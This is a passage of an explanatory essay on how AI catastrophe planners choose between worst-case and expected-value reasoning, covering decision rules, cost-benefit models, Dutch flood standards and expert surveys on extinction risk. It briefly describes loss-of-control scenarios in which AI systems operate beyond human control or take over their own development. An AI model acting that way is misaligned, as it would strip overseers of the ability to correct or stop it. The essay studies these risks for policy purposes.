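# When AI preparedness should plan for the worst case and when it should not

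## What choice does the planner face?

AI preparedness is the work that governments and companies do in advance to prevent, contain or recover from a disaster in which artificial intelligence plays a central part. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early paper on the US government's readiness, used the phrase to mean the ability to detect and prepare for urgent AI threats to national security. It took its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials must also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will arrive.

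Prevention aims to stop the disaster from starting. For example, firms that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Containment limits the damage once something has gone wrong, for instance by splitting an infected computer network into segments. Response is broader than containment and includes noticing the incident, confirming it, deciding who has authority to act, and removing the cause. Recovery restores normal life afterwards, with the help of offline backups or stockpiled vaccines, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists many such measures and finds little evidence on how well most of them would work against harm from AI.

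Research on losing control of AI systems deals almost entirely with prevention, according to Gruetzemacher (2026) in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. A year earlier, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that response planning lacked even a clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

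Most of the debate concerns a few kinds of catastrophe. In a large cyberattack, attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, and knock out services such as power or banking. In an engineered pandemic, someone uses expert-level help from an AI system to make and release a dangerous pathogen. In a loss of human control, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree most about loss of control. According to Bengio and colleagues, some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

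Lawmakers set the bar for "catastrophic" much lower than extinction. *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's law on developers of the most capable AI models, defines the term to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Planners must therefore consider events ranging from the scale of a bad industrial accident to those with no precedent, and a measure that makes sense for one end of that range may be absurd for the other.

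### Two ways to be wrong

A planner can err by preparing heavily for a disaster that does not come or by being unready for one that does. The first error wastes money and can also deprive people of useful technology that precautions slowed or blocked. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its people exposed in the meantime.

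With the same data, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who wrote about tests of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, harm animals. Too many false alarms lead the regulator to control the chemicals too strictly, and too many missed effects lead it to be too lax. A stricter standard of proof reduces the false alarms but increases the misses. Doctors face a similar choice with a patient at risk of an illness. They can monitor the patient or treat aggressively, which has side effects even for someone who would never have fallen ill.

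Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but it often comes late, and sometimes it is still missing afterwards. If ten years pass without an AI disaster, it may be hard to tell whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How a planner should weigh the two errors depends a good deal on how much people know about the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Roulette involves risk in this sense, and so does an activity known to kill one participant in 100,000. Nobody can say who will die, but an insurer can use the death rate to set a price.

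In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known examples of uncertainty for which no one can calculate the odds. They included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. On such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and that they generally behave as if they had properly calculated the odds.

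Economists now use the term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which planners can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) repeats an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number. Sunstein suspects that AI may also involve this kind of uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20 or 60 percent.

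Some economists deny that there are events to which people can't assign probabilities. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about traffic and strangers, and that this doesn't show that the dogs, or their owner, have good grounds for those probabilities. That seems right, but it leaves open how often planners have no grounds at all for a probability, and Sunstein thinks this is rare. He suggests that they can more often give a range, for instance that the chance of catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent, without being able to say anything about where in that range it lies.

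Deep uncertainty is a broader condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or which values should guide the choice. Climate policy is the standard example. Several dozen groups around the world run their own climate models. Each model may produce quite definite forecasts, but, as Manski notes, nobody has found an accepted way to say which model is best.

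One problem can contain both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from the published literature. It averages over the uncertain quantities inside the models in the usual way, but it does not average across the 100 structures. Instead, it looks for a policy that would not turn out badly wrong under any of them.

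Some writers, including Dominitz and Manski (2025) in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use the two terms as synonyms. Keeping them separate is useful for AI, because the debate contains many conflicting probabilities. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, while most governments still prepare by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. The United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Such a system handles a threat poorly when its likelihood is disputed, however serious the threat really is.

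### A table to work with

Decision theory, the formal study of such choices, starts with a list of options, a list of possible futures, and a figure for how each option turns out in each future. The table below has three options and three futures. Its figures are losses in billions of dollars, so smaller is better. They are invented to show how the rules work and are not estimates of what AI will do.

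| Option | No disaster | Serious incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Watch only | 1 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Staged plan | 10 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Halt | 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,400 |

"Watch only" means paying a small staff to follow events. The "staged plan" spends more at the start, on things like backups and drills, and holds back its more expensive measures until a trigger is reached. A trigger is a measurement, fixed in advance, that sets off the next step. The "halt" stops work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It loses about 2,000 whatever happens, mostly in forgone benefits, such as medicines delayed by years. A catastrophe adds another 400, since systems already in use can still do harm, and so can developers who ignore the halt.

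The columns describe the situation the planner faces before the planner's own measures take effect. "Catastrophe" means that the conditions for one are present, such as a capable enough system and someone ready to misuse it. A measure that prevents most of the harm reduces the loss in that column but does not change the column's probability. The planner can therefore use the same probabilities for all three options, if any are available.

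The table's three columns also leave a lot out. A loss of $5 trillion is very large but finite, and there is no column for human extinction. The table measures deaths, delayed cures and broken machinery in money, which some people will reject outright. It includes only futures that somebody thought of, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory in this form covers known unknowns, not possibilities that nobody has listed.

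### Why the hard part is hard

Some options a planner can throw out without knowing any probabilities. Suppose an official proposes a fourth option, a version of the staged plan in which two agencies duplicate each other's work, with losses of 15, 60 and 3,000. It does worse than the staged plan if there is no disaster and exactly as badly otherwise. The staged plan dominates it. In general, writing L(a, s) for the loss from option a in future s, option a dominates option b if

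L(a, s) ≤ L(b, s) in every future s, and L(a, s) < L(b, s) in at least one.

Nearly all decision theorists agree that a planner should drop dominated options, but they disagree about how to choose among the rest. No option in the table dominates another, because watching does best if no disaster comes, the staged plan does best in a serious incident, and the halt does best in a catastrophe. Manski calls the choice among undominated options the "fundamentally hard part" of deciding under uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski similarly quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

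Theorists offer rules, each of which reduces a row of the table to one number so that the planner can compare the rows.

Under the expected value rule, which has roots in the 1700s, the planner multiplies an option's loss in each possible future by the probability of that future, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the lowest total. If a serious incident has a probability of 1 percent and a catastrophe 0.1 percent, the planner should choose to watch only under this rule, because the expected loss is about $8 billion, compared with $13.5 billion for the staged plan and about $2,001 billion for the halt.

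Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the planner ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in 1950. Here the planner would choose the halt, which never loses more than 2,400.

Leonard Savage suggested the minimax regret rule in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, because he thought looking only at the worst case was too pessimistic. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. Under this rule, the planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here the planner would choose the staged plan, which has a largest regret of 600, compared with 1,999 for the halt and 2,600 for watching.

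Two other approaches change the problem before solving it. One looks for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, usually far more than three. The other postpones part of the decision and ties later steps to triggers. The staged plan is a simple example of this second approach.

The same table gives three different answers, depending on the rule the planner uses. Two officials could accept every figure in it and still disagree about whether to halt frontier AI, because one wants to limit the worst that can happen and the other is willing to rely on the probabilities. A planner who settled how dangerous AI is would still have to choose a rule, so disputes about AI preparedness are not always about the danger, though they often sound that way.

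The figures in the table were chosen to make the rules disagree, but in real choices the rules sometimes agree. Mengesha and colleagues rated a set of government capabilities against a range of AI crisis scenarios, then ranked them under five decision rules of their own. The ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries came near the top under almost all of the rules. But under the rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions dropped almost to nothing and containing AI systems already in deployment came first. The study was a small pilot, covering 13 of 65 capabilities with at most two ratings for each.

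## How much spending does expected value justify?

At the probabilities used so far, 1 percent for a serious incident and 0.1 percent for a catastrophe, the expected value rule favours watching only. The answer changes if both disasters are ten times as likely, which leaves 89 percent for no disaster. The expected loss from watching, in billions of dollars, is then

0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 200 + 0.01 × 5,000 ≈ 70.9.

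The table below gives the result for all three options in both cases.

| Option | Incident 1%, catastrophe 0.1% | Incident 10%, catastrophe 1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Watch only | 8.0 | 70.9 |
| Staged plan | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Halt | 2,001 | 2,006 |

With the high probabilities, the planner should adopt the staged plan. It loses $9 billion more than watching if no disaster comes, but saves $140 billion in a serious incident and $2 trillion in a catastrophe. The expected savings are $3.4 billion at the low probabilities and $34 billion at the high ones. If incidents stay ten times as likely as catastrophes, the break-even probability of catastrophe between the staged plan and watching is about 0.26 percent. The halt has the lowest expected loss only if a catastrophe is more than about 77 percent likely.

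Governments call this procedure cost-benefit analysis, and US agencies have had to do it for major regulations since the Reagan administration. To apply it to disasters that kill people, they need to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists estimate that price from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. They ask people directly, or they look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, which is not a measure of what any particular person is worth.

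The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The surveys and wage studies behind such figures mostly concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. Estimates of AI risk are often a hundred times larger, and applying the same method to them gives surprisingly large sums. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, more than the average American produces in a year.

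### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around that calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

In the model, a typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. The period lasts about ten years. At the end of it AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), and otherwise people go on to a future worth V to them. More safety spending lowers the probability but leaves less to consume now. The person chooses x to make

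u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

as large as possible, where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in safety as it would have done in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption, $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180.

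For a rough answer, Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, so 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and he suggests that a country could sensibly spend at least that share of GDP.

The full model drops the assumption of fixed effectiveness, so each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. With these inputs, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. From the baseline, halving the starting risk lowers the figure to 8.3 percent, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5 percent.

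Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about two thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

Zero is the right answer in the model when even the first dollar buys too little safety. As an approximation, that happens when

share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years in the period × willingness to pay < 1.

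Willingness to pay here means the amount people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, which is 0.6 of a year's GDP in the baseline. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. The country should also spend nothing if spending were five times less effective, which would lower the product from 3 to 0.6. The runs with zero spending mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

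The large baseline figure is hard to reconcile with the inputs. At 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, the total bill is about a year and a half of national output, or about $134,000 per person. Yet Jones values removing a 1 percent risk entirely at $100,000 per person, and the baseline programme removes only a third of it. The equations count ten years of safety spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of the consumption that people give up to pay for it, which appears to be the cause of the discrepancy. If the cost side also covers ten years, the 10 drops out of the condition above, the product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so their 8.1 percent average is probably much too high as well.

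This correction lowers the numbers a lot but still leaves a case for spending. If spending is as effective as Jones assumes, the first dollars pay for themselves once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers he cites was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though such forecasts are disputed.

A planner can also calculate, without the model, how much a given budget must reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. If 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion, slightly more than a year of US GDP. Dividing the budget by $34 trillion gives the reduction, in percentage points, needed to break even.

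| Yearly spending, for ten years | Total | Cut in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---:|---:|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 points |
| 1% of GDP | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points |
| 8.1% of GDP (Jones's average) | $25 trillion | 0.7 points |
| 15.8% of GDP (Jones's baseline) | $49 trillion | 1.4 points |

The baseline budget would have to remove more risk than the baseline contains. The smaller budgets are much easier to defend, and Jones has tended to emphasize them since. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. In the abstract of the study's final version, published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026), Jones defends spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases considered. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones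 said he could not give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

Another model produces even larger sums. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society would give up 70 percent or more of its yearly consumption to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. That figure is for removing the whole risk, so it doesn't justify a government spending nearly as much on measures that might remove a tenth of the risk, or none of it.

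### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Nobody has data on this. Jones says the 0.01 in his rough calculation "seems plausible", and his baseline assumption about a year's GDP is not based on measurement either. Lashkari (2025), in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, went through the derivation step by step and put two question marks over the point where the 0.01 comes in.

According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats this same gap as the central problem in regulating the speed of AI development. Gan models a regulator who must promise to cap both the monthly risk and the delay to new AI systems before learning how productive safety research is. In the paper's main scenario, the regulator can keep both promises only if that research is at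 least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

Published assumptions about the effectiveness of safety spending differ greatly. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of national output lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, a cut of a quarter. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, a cut of about a third. This proportional reduction is larger than the one in Jones's baseline, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Gan says the figures in that paper come from a scenario built on people's judgments of risk and are not estimates.

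Safety spending may not even reduce the risk, because safety research can also help developers build more capable systems. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development, so a planner can't treat safety as a separate purchase, like a vaccine. A measure that slows AI development has costs that a safety budget leaves out. He also notes that all US investment in AI was about 1 percent of GDP at the time. A safety programme costing 8 percent would have been about eight times that amount, and it is hard to see what the money would have bought.

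Information security offers a rule of thumb for spending when effectiveness is unclear. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents a result that Gordon and Loeb proved in 2002 for data breaches. Under fairly broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. It is often far smaller, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to fix. For a 1 percent risk of extinction, the ceiling would be about 4 percent of GDP a year over ten years. Nobody has shown that the result carries over from data breaches to human extinction, but the limit doesn't depend on guessing how effective each measure is.

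### A cheaper programme

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures and ask whether it is worth the price. They set out to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They are responding to writers who defend such spending by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They object that if the loss of those lives outweighs nearly everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minute reductions in risk, and voters would throw out any government that tried.

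The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Its probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Combined and spread evenly over the century, these come to about 1.85 percent per decade. At that rate, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

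Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At the lowest official value of $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume all the benefit arrives ten years later and discount it at 7 percent a year, the highest rate US regulators use, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit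 to them alone exceeds the programme's cost.

Most of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, but the figure of 0.1 percentage points is harder to assess. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that all fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and they may well be right, but they support it only by appealing to its plausibility. If the programme prevented a catastrophe in only one world in 2,000, it would fail their test.

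The case is strongest for pandemics, which take up most of the budget. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so cutting their yearly probability from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. This estimate relies on past pandemics rather than a forecast of an unprecedented event. AI safety has no such record, but it takes up little of the budget, at up to $10 billion for the decade. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it has about one chance in 65,000 of preventing a global catastrophe. A planner can be very unsure about AI and still think the chance is at least that high.

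Additional spending becomes harder to justify as earlier precautions reduce the risk. In an illustrative example from Shulman and Thornley, safer laboratory research and a pathogen-monitoring network would each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic. Whichever comes first lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the other then lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley accept that cost-benefit analysis therefore gives little support to the most expensive precautions. A $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would, on their cautious figures, be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the bill.

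In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) raises two problems that also apply to Shulman and Thornley. First, adding up the value of individual lives assumes that the death of everyone is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Second, money spent on preventing extinction protects every country, so each government has a reason to let others pay. A crash barrier, by contrast, benefits the citizens of the government that approves it.

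Asteroid defence allows a rough test, since an asteroid could also kill everyone and the benefits also cross borders. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, and lowered the ten-year probability of losing its population by about 12 in a million. That is $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. In a 2023 poll, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid monitoring to be a top priority for NASA, so public indifference does not obviously explain the low spending. Her figures measure what governments have been willing to spend, which may be too little. Chevalier regards Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly more in reducing AI risk, as incontrovertible.

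### How the Dutch set the height of their dikes

The Netherlands has used this kind of calculation for 70 years to decide how much protection to buy against a disaster that could devastate the country. On 1 February 1953 the sea flooded the southwest, killing more than 1,800 people, covering 150,000 hectares and destroying about 9,000 buildings (Van Dantzig 1956, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*). The damage came to about 10 percent of GDP. Until then, engineers had strengthened dikes mainly from experience, without aiming for a stated level of safety (TU Delft, *Optimization Example*).

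The government set up a committee, and the committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. He treated it as an economic problem. A higher dike costs more to build but makes a flood less likely, so the country should keep raising it until the last centimetre costs as much as the flood damage it prevents on average. In the version that Dutch planners use now, and leaving aside rising water levels, the yearly probability of a flood is

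P(h) = P₀ × e^(−αh),

where P₀ is the probability before any work, h is the added height and α is a number that describes how quickly extreme water levels become rarer. Each extra centimetre removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Jones uses a curve of the same shape for AI, with dollars in place of centimetres. The Dutch estimate α from data on tides, storms and rivers, while Jones has to assume his equivalent.

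The Dutch parliament wrote flood protection standards into law in 1958, and later rules extended them to the rivers. The standards range from a yearly flood probability of 1 in 1,250 along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 for the most important stretches of coast. A common American standard is 1 in 100.

By the 2000s these standards were out of date. The population had nearly doubled since 1953 and the economy had grown fivefold, so a flood would destroy much more. The government asked a second Delta Committee how to protect the country from climate change over the very long term. Its report, *Working together with water* (2008), recommended making the standards at least ten times stricter. *Twelve recommendations for the future*, a list of the committee's proposals, applied this to every diked area. The dike work for the higher standards alone would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion.

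The government had already ordered a cost-benefit study, described in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014). Eijgenraam had earlier found an error in Van Dantzig's solution. The solution also held the target flood probability constant over time, although the acceptable probability should fall as the land behind a dike grows richer. Kind (2014) reports that an earlier study of the Rhine and Meuse had found the legal standards efficient on average, but Eijgenraam and colleagues add that the standards were probably too low for about half of the river areas.

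The team divided the country's main dikes into 652 sections and worked out the cost of raising each one by 20 different amounts. They simulated where the water would go after a breach and how many people would die. A survey of people in flood-prone areas put the value of a statistical life at about €6 million for floods, compared with €2.5 million for road accidents. People were willing to pay more for the government to look after dikes because they had no control over them.

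The team found that stricter standards were worth the money in only three regions: parts of the Rhine and Meuse, the south of Flevoland around the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. The work there would cost €3.7 billion and, by 2017, reduce expected flood damage across the country from about €300 million a year to €100 million. These investments would earn at least 5.5 percent in their first year. The investments the committee wanted everywhere else would earn about 1 percent on average, and the team advised postponing them.

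A uniform tenfold increase would have been unnecessary in most areas and too small in a few river areas. Those river areas had a legal standard of 1 in 1,250 but needed better than 1 in 40,000, which is more than thirty times stricter. Officials had set the strictest standards on the coast, where the land is lowest, but the simulations showed that floods would be deepest along the rivers.

In 2012 the state secretary responsible for the dikes accepted that only the three regions needed new standards, and the committee's chairman later agreed. The team calls the €7.8 billion difference a saving, although the government had never committed to the larger sum.

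The Dutch results were imprecise. Where the best estimate of the right standard was 1 in 2,000 a year, the 80 percent confidence interval ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. After very high water in 1993 and 1995, engineers also had to accept that extreme river flows were more common than they had thought. But the ranking of the regions held across the whole range of assumptions, so the government could tell where to spend first without being sure of the exact standard.

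Planners for AI lack most of what made this possible. Dutch engineers had measurements of water levels that they could extend to rarer events, and they understood how water breaks through a dike. They could calculate what another half metre of dike would do because the sea does not adapt to defences, as a human attacker or a capable AI system might. The team could also study each diked area separately, since a flood in one hardly changes the chance of a flood in the next, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause trouble everywhere at once. To copy the Dutch ranking, an AI planner would need to know at least which measures remove more risk per dollar. That is easier to find out than how much risk each measure removes, but nobody has yet done so for most AI measures.

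## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Every calculation in the last section used a probability of catastrophe. Jones used 1 percent, and Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimate of 10 percent for the coming century. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, so researchers mostly collect the judgments of experts or trained forecasters. A few break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

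### Surveys and tournaments

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about four times as many as in its previous survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes three versions of the question about extinction, and each participant answered one. The version that most people saw asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently. Another named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third asked about the next 100 years.

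In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about world events. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds, and the tournament paid those who persuaded others. One question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

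| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same as the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
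| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The question about losing control of AI drew a median answer twice as high as the general question did. It should have drawn lower answers, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large, so the wording probably explains most of the gap. Wording also affects forecast dates. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, researchers gave median dates more than 69 years apart for two descriptions of machines able to do people's work.

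The tournament was meant to narrow disagreement, but it mostly failed. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

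Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard, with a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most. AI researchers are also a selected group, and they are not obviously better informed on this subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The specialists who know those concepts best often chose the field because they were already worried.

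Individual estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent, and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent and called it "ridiculously high".

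Newer surveys have asked more about progress and policy. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same kinds of people. Its median expert expects that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That preference can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because one researcher might want to slow down at a 2 percent risk while another might carry on at 20 percent.

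Breaking the catastrophe into steps makes the reasoning easier to inspect. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates multiplied a chain of conditional probabilities to get about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates warns that averages mislead when each step is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because a few high combinations pull the average up. Suppose a planner thinks there is a three in four chance that the true risk is 0.1 percent and a one in four chance that it is 10 percent. The average is about 2.6 percent, which matches neither possibility. The planner should still use 2.6 percent under the expected value rule, because it includes the losses expected if the risk is 10 percent. Using the median of 0.1 percent would ignore those losses. Planners face the same choice with the survey of AI researchers, where the mean is three times the median.

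### Forecasts of progress were too slow

Nobody can yet score forecasts of extinction, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts, made for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, predicted faster progress than most but were also too low.

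| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
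| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

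These errors bear on catastrophe only in part. A forecast of AI extinction combines two judgments:

probability of catastrophe = probability that dangerous systems arrive in time × probability of catastrophe if they do.

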